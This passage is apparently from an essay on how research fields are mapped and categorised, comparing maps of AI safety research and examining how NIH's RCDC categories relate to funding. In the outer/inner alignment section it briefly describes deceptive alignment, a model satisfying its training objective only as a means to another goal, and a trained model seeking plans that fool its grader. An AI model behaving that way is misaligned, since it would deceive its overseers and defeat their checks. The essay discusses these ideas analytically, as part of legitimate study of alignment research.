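Mistakes seem to be common. *Challenges to the validity of topic reconstruction* (2021) tested whether software could find topics that the researchers had already identified in atomic, molecular and optical physics. They paired each of two ways of linking papers, direct citation and shared references, with each of two algorithms. None of the four combinations found all the small topics at any single level of detail, and none found the medium-sized topics at all. The researchers call their results "discomforting" and conclude that a map-maker probably needs several methods to find most of the topics in a set of papers.

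The maps probably differ partly because the algorithms were not made for mapping research. Held (2022), in *Know thy tools! Limits of popular algorithms used for topic reconstruction*, points out that they are general tools for finding communities in networks. Each has its own built-in properties, and researchers rarely ask whether these suit scientific topics.

The other difficulty is that topics don't have clear boundaries. Glaeser (2024) describes a topic as a part of scientific knowledge that a number of researchers perceive as developing together. Such topics share papers, researchers and journals, and look different to people who work on them than to people who don't. If that is right, a map that gives each paper only one place would misrepresent some topics even if its algorithm worked perfectly.

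More than one map of the same research can also be defensible. *Clustering scientific publications based on citation relations* (2015) tested two methods on scientometrics, the quantitative study of science. One method produced a single cluster of 254 papers on bibliometric networks. The other produced two clusters, of 163 and 69 papers, and the larger one also covered interdisciplinary research. The researchers, who knew the field, judged both results "reasonable" but preferred the single cluster.

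The astrophysics maps differed in a similar way on inflation and dark energy. Inflation is the very rapid expansion of the early universe, and dark energy is the name for whatever is speeding up its expansion now. The two mixed maps separated these subjects, and the other six combined them. The phenomena are distinct, but some theories connect them, and Velden and colleagues think an expert could learn something from either arrangement. A funder with a budget line for each topic on the map would have two lines for these subjects if the map separated them and one if it combined them.

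### Four maps of AI safety

Published maps of AI safety are a less controlled comparison than the astrophysics experiment, because their makers started with different papers. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) included an early machine-made map of the field with five divisions. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) looked for safety research on a citation map covering all science, run by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed papers. People did most of the work on the *Shallow review*, discussed in earlier sections, but used language models to help filter and sort the links.

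| Map | Corpus | Method | Main divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, and arXiv papers, up to 2022 | Clustering of text embeddings | Agent alignment; alignment foundations; tool alignment; AI governance; value alignment |
| Toner and Acharya | 15,197 papers in eight clusters | Citation clusters, selected by keyword and by hand | Robustness; interpretability; reward learning |
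| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 papers, found by a search that ended in November 2023 | Clusters of terms that appear together | Human and social concerns; safe reinforcement learning; supervised learning; adversarial attacks |
| *Shallow review* | About 800 links, mostly from December 2024 to November 2025 | Drafted and revised by hand | Black-box and white-box methods, with evaluation and other subjects in their own sections |

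In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for what it does. Reward learning means inferring what to reward from human behaviour or feedback, instead of specifying the goal in advance. An adversarial attack gives a system input designed to make it fail, such as a slightly altered photograph. Kirchner and colleagues use "agent alignment" for systems that act in an environment and "tool alignment" for systems that turn an input into an output. Their example of a tool in 2022 was the large language model, but many language models now work as agents, so the boundary is already out of date.

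No heading appears in all four rows. The differences have several sources, and only some of them show that the categories are contingent.

### Differences that come from the corpus

Kirchner and colleagues' largest cluster was alignment foundations, with 988 items. It covers attempts to give alignment clear and rigorous concepts, and most of that work appeared on the Alignment Forum. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out forums, and they say this omits a central place for discussion. That exclusion made a large foundations category unlikely, whatever method they used.

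They also sorted their papers by hand into eight types of risk. The largest type was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data and corrupted inputs. The smallest was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an agent would accept correction or rewrite its own code. Their search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary machine-learning research on noisy data. A different search might well have changed the order.

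How a map divides safety research also depends on what other literature it covers. Toner and Acharya used a map that sorted 1.9 million AI papers into nearly 2,000 clusters. Their eight safety clusters held less than 1% of those papers. They also found a ninth cluster, a "grab bag" of 1,268 publications about superintelligence, the future of AI and public attitudes, with some technical safety work. Only about 41% of it was relevant to safety. Much of what Kirchner and colleagues divided into foundations, governance and value alignment would probably have gone into this one cluster, if CSET's databases included it at all.

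The map of 49 million documents showed a similar effect for astrophysics. It put almost all the papers on cosmology, stars and the sun into a few very large topics, but divided papers at the edge of the field into many small topics with links to subjects such as geology and climate science. Programs divide a field more finely when they sort only papers from that field.

Maps can also differ because their corpora end at different dates. A map that ended in 2022 could not have shown research from 2025. Categories added to cover newer research reflect new evidence, so they don't show that the old categories were arbitrary.

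### Differences that come from the method

Other differences would remain even if everyone used the same papers. Toner and Acharya chose robustness, interpretability and reward learning before they looked at the citation map. They drew on a breakdown of safety research by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and a list of research topics from the funder Open Philanthropy. They then found 42 clusters with matching keywords and cut the list to eight by reading titles and abstracts. A ninth cluster was outside their three areas, so they described it in an appendix. They say that the three areas do not cover all of AI safety.

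Kirchner and colleagues used a common rule of thumb to choose five clusters. They plotted the variation remaining inside the clusters as the number of clusters increased, and looked for the point where adding clusters began to reduce it less. They acknowledge that this choice is partly subjective. They named each cluster by looking at who published most in it and skimming some of the articles, so the names also depend on what they already knew about those researchers.

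*A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a forum post about the project, calls the team's approach comparatively unbiased and suggests that funders could use the differences between its map and others to find neglected areas. The team later added more arXiv papers and found that the five clusters still occupied separate regions of the enlarged map. A commenter asked whether the clusters would look different if the new papers had been there from the start. One of the team replied that they might look "slightly different", because nobody had run the clustering again. The check was useful because the old divisions could have become unrecognizable, but it doesn't show that the larger corpus would have produced the same five clusters.

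The *Shallow review* provides the clearest evidence that the categories are a choice. In 2024 its main division was between "control" and "understanding". In 2025 the compilers replaced this with "black-box" and "white-box", roughly according to whether a method uses a model's internal workings. The probe for deceptive models is clearly a white-box method, but under the 2024 division it could have gone on either side, since a probe helps people understand a model and can also help them control it.

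The *Methodology* page of the *Shallow review* attributes the new structure to changes in the field, which is plausible because the list had grown from about 300 links to about 800. But the compilers also chose to define research agendas less by their leaders' charisma and more by the type of solution, a choice they could have made in 2024. They describe the taxonomy as specific to its year and expect to change it again.

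The compilers also asked a language model to update the taxonomy bottom-up from the papers, and tried automated clustering. They rejected both because they judged the results not very good. They had already drafted a taxonomy of their own, so it is hard to tell whether the machine-made versions were bad or just unfamiliar. Models have also improved a lot since 2025. Still, the compilers knew the papers well, and it would be odd to dismiss their opinion. The episode at least shows that people don't automatically replace a handmade map with a machine-made one, even when the machine-made one is much less work.

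### What agreement between maps would show

Defenders of automated maps can reasonably reply that different methods have different faults. If a citation map and a text map both produce the same group of papers, the most likely explanation is that the group reflects something in the research. Differences over papers at the edges would then matter much less than agreement on the core.

The astrophysics experiment gives this reply considerable support. Velden and colleagues looked for sets of papers that all eight maps kept together in one topic. The 13 largest sets contained 23,217 papers, about 21% of the total, on subjects such as gamma-ray bursts, black holes and eclipsing pairs of stars. These papers stayed together even on the maps with 31 and 32 topics, where papers are easier to separate than on a map with 11. Most of the maps also had a similar overall layout, with cosmology at one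 end, the sun and planets at the other, and the rest of astrophysics in between. Velden and colleagues suggest that the maps look more alike if readers treat the field as a continuous landscape and pay less attention to the borders between topics. They add that small differences matter to anyone looking for emerging topics or evaluating a single research group.

The maps of AI safety also share a few central topics. Adversarial attacks are one of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's four clusters and make up almost all of Toner and Acharya's largest cluster (4,406 papers). Learning what people want by observing them is probably another shared topic. Abbeel and Russell are among the five most prolific authors in Kirchner and colleagues' agent-alignment cluster, and each co-wrote one of the three most cited papers in Toner and Acharya's reward-learning clusters. One map used text and the other used citations,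 so the agreement looks real, although the two categories have different names.

CSET's map provides a smaller test of stability. A major update redrew the map after Toner and Acharya had identified their eight clusters but before they published. The clusters no longer existed in their original form, but each had a fairly similar successor, so someone looking for research on adversarial examples would still have found it.

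Interpretability is a weaker case. It is one of Toner and Acharya's three areas and a large part of the *Shallow review*, but it is not one of Kirchner and colleagues' five clusters or Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's four. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh instead count it under lack of monitoring, one of eight types of risk they adapted from a DeepMind list. Toner and Acharya also started from DeepMind's categories, so agreement between these two maps is less informative than it looks.

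Maps can also agree because they all miss the same things. The *Shallow review* says that it tried to include early and unclear work but mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. Kirchner and colleagues similarly warn that counting articles favours questions that are easy to write about. A problem that nobody knows how to turn into a paper would be missing from all four maps.

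Adversarial attacks are probably the category that depends least on the mapmaker's choices, because competent people working with that period's literature would have had trouble avoiding it. It is much easier to imagine a map without "tool alignment" or the division between black-box and white-box methods. But even a cluster that every method finds reflects what researchers have chosen to study. Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have drawn attention away from related problems in robustness. If so, the cluster is real, but it would have been different if other topics had been fashionable.

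## Divisions within alignment research that a map could fix in place

A map usually reuses divisions that researchers already make, some of which are disputed. Someone who makes "safety" and "ethics" the two main branches of a taxonomy has taken a side in a dispute, perhaps unknowingly. The same is true of separating outer from inner alignment, technical from sociotechnical alignment, or problems that decision-makers recognize from problems they overlook.

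### Safety and ethics

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that a superintelligent system could escape human control, and AI ethics to critical theory and the social study of technology. Safety researchers mostly ask how to keep a capable system under control, while ethics researchers ask whom a system harms and whose interests it serves.

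Ethics researchers commonly complain that work on unlikely catastrophes draws money and talent away from harms that are already happening. Engineers on the safety side commonly complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to turn into changes to a model.

The division has let each side develop its own methods. About 10% of the ethics papers that Silva and Oduro counted used studies of people, compared with 1% of the safety papers, while attacks on models were six times as common in the safety papers. But the division also makes it hard to see when a solution from one side causes a problem that the other side studies. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. These are failures of safety measures, but the researchers presented and published them as ethics research.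 A safety team that reads only the safety branch of a map could easily miss them.

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the gap between safety and ethics research. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, keeping only those that matched their keywords and that a language model judged relevant. Papers that matched only safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", counted as pure safety. Those that matched only ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", counted as pure ethics, and the rest were mixed. They labelled authors by combining the scores of their papers, then looked at who had written papers together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one group.

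However, 51% of the authors with at least two papers were mixed, and the 83.1% figure seems to leave them out. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were within their own camp. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, these figures imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 491 of 591 collaborations within a camp, or 83.1%, so the total includes no collaborations with mixed authors unless each of those authors was assigned to one side. The same data would support the headline that half of the authors with at least two papers use the vocabulary of both camps.

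The separation is still real in one sense, because Roytburg and Miller found much more collaboration within camps than they got by shuffling the labels at random. But this test is easy to pass, because people mostly write papers with others who study similar things. A division between interpretability and reinforcement learning would probably pass it too.

Another of their measures suggests a milder divide. They checked how many pairs of authors could be linked through a chain of at most five collaborations, and found such links for 16.9% of pairs with one author from each camp, 23.6% of pairs within safety and 15.0% of pairs within ethics. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be linked in this way to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

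The result also depends on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro compared their definition with Roytburg and Miller's, which is broader. On the 4,317 papers that both studies covered, Silva and Oduro's first pass matched 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27.3% of their safety labels. It put most of the other papers they had labeled "safety" under reliability or general machine learning.

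In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sorted 3,555 papers into ethics and safety by where they came from. The ethics papers were everything published at two conferences, AIES and FAccT, since 2018. The safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engaged with the other field and one for how far it brought the two fields together.

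| Position | Engages with the other field | Brings the fields together | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Little | Substantially | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Substantially | Substantially | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Substantially | Little | 32 |

Confrontation was more common in the ethics papers (1.48%, against 0.34% in safety), and bridging was more common in the safety papers (2.14%, against 1.19%). These percentages are small, and the scoring was difficult. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, Cohen's kappa was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for bringing the fields together. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where convinced, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

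The name of the largest group is a bigger problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper gets the label just for not discussing them. Someone who writes about how robots can explore safely, and never mentions fairness, is probably not refusing to discuss it. Most papers in any specialty say little about the neighbouring one, and it is hard to know whether 95.4% is unusual without a comparison to other neighbouring specialties.

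Both studies put papers into two camps before measuring the distance between the camps, so neither could have found three camps, or one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this, calling the two-way split a practical assumption. A map-maker who cites either study as evidence for separate safety and ethics branches would be reasoning in a circle.

Roytburg and Miller want safety and ethics researchers to share benchmarks and conferences. They note that even IASEAI, an association founded to bring the two fields together, tends to put them in separate tracks in its calls for papers. But there are good arguments for some separation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think a forced merger could weaken independent lines of research, and Silva and Oduro warn against absorbing research on race into safety on safety's existing terms. A single heading that also held thousands of papers on attacking models could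 make it hard to find the 77 papers in Silva and Oduro's study that name Black communities. Listing papers that fit both fields, such as one on a biased toxicity filter, under both headings would avoid this without settling whether the fields should merge.

### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named the outer and inner alignment problems. Outer alignment means making the training objective match what the developers intend, and it fails when they reward the wrong thing. Inner alignment means making the model's own objective match the training objective. It can fail even when developers reward the right thing, because the model may learn to pursue something else.

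Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. Two objectives would earn exactly the same reward:

- *O*₁ = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise
- *O*₂ = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise

In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that learned *O*₂ will walk competently to a red object instead of a door. If the developers wanted it to reach doors, their reward was correct and outer alignment succeeded, but inner alignment failed.

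This way of dividing the problem suggests useful experiments, such as changing the colour of the doors to see what the agent does. It also includes a more worrying case, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, where a model could understand the training objective and satisfy it only as a means to some other goal. On this scheme, the imaginary paper about a probe for deceptive models would go under inner alignment.

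The definition is narrower than the term's use often is. Strictly, inner alignment concerns a model that is itself an optimizer, one that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues say that not all trained models do this, and that developers might not need to solve inner alignment if they could prevent such models from arising. A model that only follows learned habits could still do harm, but it would have no internal objective to compare with the training objective. A taxonomy with only "outer" and "inner" branches would have no category for that failure.

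The best-known objection is alignment researcher Alex Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). Turner criticizes a plan in which developers write an objective that captures what they want, train a model on it, and get the model to care only about that objective.

Suppose the developers want diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and they train a model to seek high grades. If they succeed completely, the model cares only about grades, and a plan that fools the grader is as good to it as one that works. The developers then need a grader that a very capable system can't fool, which Turner thinks is harder than alignment itself. Getting a model to care only about the grade may also be harder, and Turner points out that human values did not develop that way. Turner compares reward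 to a chisel, which shapes a statue without looking like one, and thinks developers should choose rewards for their effect on the model, even if those rewards don't describe the finished goal.

This is a strong argument against treating the two problems as steps to complete in order. It is a much weaker argument against using the distinction to describe failures, because the agent in the maze still learned the wrong thing from a correct reward. Turner accepts that the outer/inner frame has some uses and criticizes some versions of it more than others. The essay also quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who uses the terms mainly for a two-step strategy and doubts that anyone can look at a system and tell which part is outer and which is inner.

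A defender could argue that two precise problems are easier to share among researchers than one vague problem, even if each is harder. That justifies dividing a problem only if solving both parts is a sensible way to solve the whole, which Turner denies.

The terms have also changed meaning. In a later definition that Turner quotes, Hubinger describes outer alignment as finding a reward such that a model optimizing for it would be desirable, and inner alignment as explaining why training would produce that model. The question used to be whether two objectives match, and is now whether there is a good argument about training. A program that groups papers by wording would probably put both versions of "inner alignment" together. Research that treats rewards as chisels would be harder to place, since it is about rewards but doesn't try to write down the right goal.

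### Technical and sociotechnical alignment

Sociotechnical alignment concerns whether a system's behaviour is socially desirable, for example fair and respectful to its users. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* divides its 497 alignment papers, all from a database of research on language processing, into 291 that address social questions and 206 that are purely technical. Three master's students in computational linguistics made the division from titles and abstracts. Readers can evidently learn to make this division fairly consistently with help. The students' average kappa on whether a paper had a social aspect rose from 0.57 for the first 50 papers to 0.73 for the next 50, after they discussed their disagreements and got more guidance.

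The division between technical and sociotechnical work draws attention to whose preferences a model is aligned with, which technical papers often leave out. A company may train a model on ratings from paid workers and describe the result as aligned with human preferences. A technical paper will typically measure how well the model fits the ratings, while a sociotechnical one can examine who the workers were and whether anyone else would agree with them. The drawback is that the label "technical" can suggest that the question of whose preferences doesn't arise, even though a better algorithm for fitting ratings still depends on who gave them.

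Research labelled "sociotechnical" also includes engineering and safety work, so the term is not a synonym for ethics. The review analyses the 281 sociotechnical papers that deal only with text. It finds that 75 of them, more than a quarter, treat alignment as collecting preferences and optimizing for them, which is mostly engineering. Its annotators also gave 62 papers the label "safety".

In the 69 "underspecified" papers mentioned earlier, the abstract did not make clear what the system was supposed to be aligned to. This was the most common label, covering about a quarter of the 281 papers. That is a strikingly high share for research on what AI systems ought to do, but the annotators saw only titles and abstracts, and the full text of some papers may make the target clear. The review gives no matching figure for the 206 technical papers, so it doesn't show that sociotechnical work is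 vaguer. A closer reading of some of the papers does support the general complaint. Researchers used "values" for established theories in psychology, for statistical patterns inside a model and for whatever people's ratings happened to reward.

People who find sociotechnical research too vague for engineering could take this as confirmation. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* treats the vagueness as fixable. Under its framework, researchers should state separately how a system should behave, which values or norms make that behaviour desirable, how they will train or test for it, and what theory justifies these choices. Someone reducing insults in a chatbot's replies, for instance, should say whose norms determine what counts as an insult. The review notes that the framework can't settle whose norms should prevail.

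These questions would also make better facets than the two-way division, because they apply to every alignment paper. A paper on a new algorithm for fitting ratings has a method and relies on somebody's preferences, even if it doesn't mention them. But if the abstract names only the algorithm, a reader looking for work on whose preferences count probably won't find the paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a related difficulty with "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer label for work that brings social science into safety. They left it out of their study partly because they could not tell what it meant in practice.

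### Legible and illegible problems

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) divides problems by whether the people who decide to release an AI system can recognize them. A legible problem is one that company leaders and policymakers understand well enough to hold a system back until someone solves the problem. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so these decision-makers may release the system anyway. Dai describes legibility as a spectrum but simplifies it to two categories.

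Dai argues that if leaders are delaying a release until a legible problem is solved, solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Work on very legible problems could therefore do little to prevent catastrophe, or even make it more likely. Making an illegible problem legible would be worth much more.

The argument depends on leaders waiting, and often they don't. Companies have released chatbots knowing that users could trick them into giving dangerous answers. When a company will release a system regardless, solving a legible problem makes the system safer without hastening its release. Dai's argument is more convincing for problems so alarming that a company or government would actually stop. Dai still points to something a map could hide, since a long list of papers under familiar headings can make a field look well covered.

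The number of papers on a problem seems to track how easily it can be measured more closely than how readily leaders recognize it. According to Silva and Oduro, the safety frameworks of leading AI companies converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so leaders evidently recognize these dangers. Yet scheming, control, biological risk and tests for dangerous capabilities together account for only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%. Almost 94% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics. Some of the missing work probably exists in company reports, which the study excludes, but a map built from conference papers would still make these subjects look marginal.

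A branch called "illegible problems" would not be useful on any map, because listing a problem already makes it partly legible. A map-maker can at least keep headings for subjects that are hard to explain or test, which probably include agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealized agents.

### What paper counts do to a small field

Silva and Oduro's figures imply that the number of agent foundations papers rose slightly, from 6 in 2020 to 8 in 2025. The field's share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% over the same period because the yearly total grew from 34 to 1,282.

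| Group of safety papers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (about 417) |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% (6) | 60% (about 770) |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (8) |

Agent foundations went from six papers to eight, but its share of safety papers fell. Silva and Oduro mark the 2020 shares as unstable because
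there were only 34 safety papers that year, so a single paper could change a share by about three percentage points. Most of the fall came from growth in other areas, as researchers wrote many papers on attacking and restricting chat models. Interpretability's share also fell by more than 20 percentage points, even though its number of papers grew about twentyfold.

Comparing agent foundations with the conferences as a whole shows the change better. The conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, and agent foundations' share of them fell by a little over half, from about 0.09% to 0.04%. It did not keep up with the field's growth, but the decline was far smaller than the figures within safety suggest.

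A map that gave each subject space in proportion to its papers would make agent foundations less prominent as its share fell. If the map had 100 squares, agent foundations would get about 18 for the 2020 papers and less than one for the 2025 papers. A map of all six years would give its 37 papers fewer than two squares. One clustering study required at least 50 papers per topic, and under that rule agent foundations would have no heading.

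The counts behind such a map leave out the forums where much of the theoretical work appears. This is one reason they don't show that researchers tried an approach with a tiny area and gave it up, or that the field abandoned its foundations for chatbots between the two years. A reader could still draw either conclusion from the map.

Even a complete count would not show whether the subject is neglected. Six of 34 papers may have been too many in 2020, when few other people at these conferences worked on safety. Researchers may have had good reason to move to language models, which they could test directly. A theoretical subject may also need only a few capable people. But eight papers could be far too few if the theory is necessary and nobody else is developing it. Showing neglect would require evidence such as important questions that nobody is working on, or good researchers who left the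 subject because they couldn't get jobs or grants.

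## How categories steer research money

A funder can use categories to allocate grants or to describe grants it has already made. If it sets money aside for research on deception, it is using the category to allocate. If it counts last year's grants and finds that a tenth of them concerned deception, it is only describing what happened, although someone may use the count to argue for a different share next year. The worry about maps of alignment research is largely that funders will start using descriptions of the field to plan their spending.

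The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of medical research, is a good place to study how categories affect funding because it has used software to sort its grants since 2008 and also sets money aside for chosen subjects.

### How NIH sorts its grants

NIH has 27 institutes and centres, most of them devoted to a disease, an organ or a stage of life. Each used to sort its spending by its own mission, so two institutes could report on the same disease using different definitions. The National Academy of Sciences recommended a change in 1998 and again in 2003. Congress wanted consistent figures that the public could check, so the NIH Reform Act of 2006 required a single tool for the whole agency. The result is the Research, Condition, and Disease Categorization system, or RCDC.

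NIH explains the main steps in its FAQ. Some technical details come from *What is the background behind the Research, Condition and Disease Classification*, a help page from Dimensions, a research database that imitates the system.

1. NIH's experts define a category by choosing terms and concepts from a thesaurus. They don't write a definition in sentences.
2. They give the terms different weights and set a threshold for the category.
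3. At the end of the financial year, a program searches the description of every funded project for these terms. It puts the project in each category whose threshold the description reaches.
4. NIH adjusts some of the results with reporting rules that have nothing to do with the science.
5. For each category, NIH adds up the full cost of the projects and publishes the total with a list of them.

NIH gives the example of an imaginary project called "Depression in older men with diabetes", which could go under depression, aging, mental health and diabetes. If it cost $1 million, it would add $1 million to each of the four totals. The totals therefore can't be added together, but nobody has to decide whether the project is really about depression or diabetes. TRecursive, the tree of AI safety papers described earlier, requires that kind of decision for every paper.

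The program depends entirely on the description. NIH gives the example of basic research on the blood-brain barrier, which matters for treating cancer and infections but may not appear under either category.

### Categories that Congress asked for

NIH's categories are the ones that Congress and other federal agencies asked about over the years, not ones derived from a theory of medicine, and NIH lists them alphabetically. Dimensions says they reflect "the historical interest of the US Congress" and don't cover all of biomedicine. Some are as broad as neuroscience and others as narrow as ataxia telangiectasia, a rare inherited disease. NIH had 215 categories in January 2009, and its *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) has 332. Some of the agency's pages still give the outdated figure of "more than 280".

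Experts who started from physiology, or from a different legislature's questions, would have chosen many of these categories differently. The list is still reasonable for a report to Congress, which provides the money and is entitled to ask where it went. It misleads only when someone treats it as an inventory of medical problems.

NIH's answers also describe nine categories that do not go through the standard process:

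| Categories | Why NIH treats them differently |
|---|---|
| Biodefense; HIV/AIDS; pediatric AIDS; AIDS vaccines; drug abuse | Budget rules already determine what counts |
| Women's health; minority health; health disparities | The figures depend on who took part in the research, and the databases that record this don't work with RCDC |
| Human fetal tissue | Project summaries usually don't mention the type of tissue |

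A category defined by a budget rule can differ widely from the subject it names. The drug abuse category, for example, includes all spending by the National Institute on Drug Abuse and none by any other institute, so a study of heroin addiction funded by another institute would not count.

NIH also has an internal analysis tool that is more fully automated. It uses AI to group awards into topics, and NIH says experts check the labels. The official categories remain in use alongside it. Topics found by clustering may describe the research better, but Congress asks for figures on the categories it already knows and wants to compare them with last year's.

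### What the annual table does to funding

NIH says that RCDC changed neither how it funds research nor how researchers apply, and that it "does not expressly budget by category". Applications go through two rounds of expert review, and RCDC sorts only projects that NIH has already funded.

NIH's answer is convincing as an account of the procedure, but it doesn't rule out an indirect effect, because the people who decide next year's budgets can read this year's table. NIH has not published a test for this effect, and its answer has hardly changed since January 2009, when the first reports had just appeared.

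Other categories at NIH do steer money. Congress gives the institutes separate budgets, so the division between cancer and heart disease fixes a large part of the spending before anyone applies. Institutes also issue requests for applications, which set aside funds for a narrowly defined subject. Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) report in *Unexpectedness in medical research* that such requests accounted for 2% of NIH grants in 1985 and more than 25% by 2015, while their share of the money rose from 5% to 33%. An institute can also change the terms in which it wants a whole subject studied, as the mental health institute did when it moved away from standard psychiatric diagnoses.

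GAO, the congressional audit office, asked five of the largest NIH institutes how they set priorities. According to its report *National Institutes of Health* (2014), they consider scientific opportunities, the burden of disease and gaps in the research they already fund. Two of the five had their own lists of subjects, which could help them find such gaps. The cancer institute sorts its grants by more than 40 types of cancer and almost 50 other topics, and its officials told GAO that analyses based on this system help them plan. At the institute for infectious diseases, staff assign codes to each project by hand, with percentages that add up to 100.

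These internal lists seem more likely than RCDC to affect decisions, because the officials who choose what to fund use them. They are also harder for outsiders to see. But GAO only described how the institutes set priorities, and did not identify a grant that an institute would have refused if the list had been different.

### Forty categories and dollars per death

GAO also compared NIH spending across 40 RCDC categories in fiscal year 2012. It chose the categories that most closely matched the leading causes of death in the United States and worldwide, and the most common chronic conditions among American adults. Spending ranged from $13 million for fibromyalgia to $5.6 billion for cancer. HIV/AIDS received $3.1 billion, diabetes $1.1 billion and suicide $44 million.

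The comparison is descriptive and can't show that a disease received more money because it had a category, since all 40 had one. About 50 categories were on a waiting list in November 2013, and diseases on that list had no official total to look up. NIH officials also told GAO that 3% to 5% of projects were not in any category.

Figures like these matter politically because people use them to argue that a disease gets too little funding. In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*, the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best (2012) studied how this kind of argument developed. She collected data on 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007, including federal research funding, the activity of advocacy groups, and how many people died of each disease and who they were. The number of large disease charities grew from 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 by 2003, according to Healio (2012), a medical news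 service. Diseases with strong advocates received millions of dollars more than those with weaker ones.

Best also found that lobbying changed the terms of the debate for everyone. Policymakers increasingly saw patients, rather than scientists, as the beneficiaries of research money. They then needed a way to compare groups of patients, and "dollars per death" provided one. Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding* explains that advocates liked this measure because HIV/AIDS research received far more than research on any other disease, so almost every other group could show that its own disease was underfunded by comparison. The focus on which patients deserved help also put stigmatized diseases at a disadvantage, and Best looked at lung and liver cancer as examples.

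The measure is a category's funding divided by the deaths assigned to it, so it depends heavily on what the category includes. GAO's figures include pneumonia and influenza both separately and together. This table uses real funding figures but invented death counts to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Category | Funding in 2012 | Deaths (invented) | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | $115 million | 50,000 | $2,300 |
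| Influenza | $251 million | 1,000 | $251,000 |
| Pneumonia and influenza | $358 million | 51,000 | About $7,000 |

Given these numbers, an advocate for pneumonia research would want separate categories, while influenza researchers would be safer with the combined one. The combined category's funding is $8 million less than the total for the two separate categories, presumably because some projects count in both. The measure also works badly for fibromyalgia, which makes many people miserable but causes very few deaths.

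Best's study is good evidence that organized groups and research money were correlated, and following the same diseases for 19 years is much better than comparing them once. But the study is observational. A promising discovery could attract both patients' groups and research money, and a well-funded field gives a charity more to campaign about. The data also end in 2007, a year before RCDC began, so its text mining could not have caused what Best found.

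RCDC has probably made such comparisons easier. Since 2016 NIH has published deaths and prevalence next to the funding for its categories, while warning that no single measure best captures the burden of a disease. Researchers use the same categories to judge whether NIH spends sensibly. GAO cites a 2013 study of 107 diseases that used RCDC data and found a strong relationship between funding and both deaths and hospital stays. An earlier study, using data from 2004 and 2006, found only a modest correlation between funding and the burden of disease, and neither correlation shows what caused the spending.

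For alignment, the most useful lesson from Best is probably that a heading needs advocates to attract funding. Breast cancer has patients, charities and members of Congress who care about it. "Agent foundations" has a few researchers, and adding the heading to a map would not by itself give them influence over a budget.

### Results outside the funded category

Even when a category steers a grant, the research may end up outside that category. NIH's leaders have often cited this to argue against targeting particular diseases. Aslan and colleagues tried to measure how often it happens.

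One study examined 90,962 NIH grants that began between 2008 and 2016 and the publications they produced. NIH assigns categories to grants but not to publications, so the researchers trained a classifier on the grant summaries and their official categories, then ran it on the publications' abstracts. A category was "unexpected" if the publication had it and the grant did not. For example, if a grant was only under diabetes and the classifier put its paper under diabetes and obesity, obesity was an unexpected category.

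Of 1.25 million grant-publication pairs, 70% had at least one unexpected category. Some NIH categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so Aslan and colleagues merged the categories into 32 clusters, which lowered the figure to 58%. Allowing for the classifier's false positives reduced the two figures to 66% and 55%. Two experts sorted a small sample by hand, using the International Classification of Diseases. They found a change of disease in 18 of the 19 pairs where the classifier had found one, and in 4 of the 19 where it hadn't.

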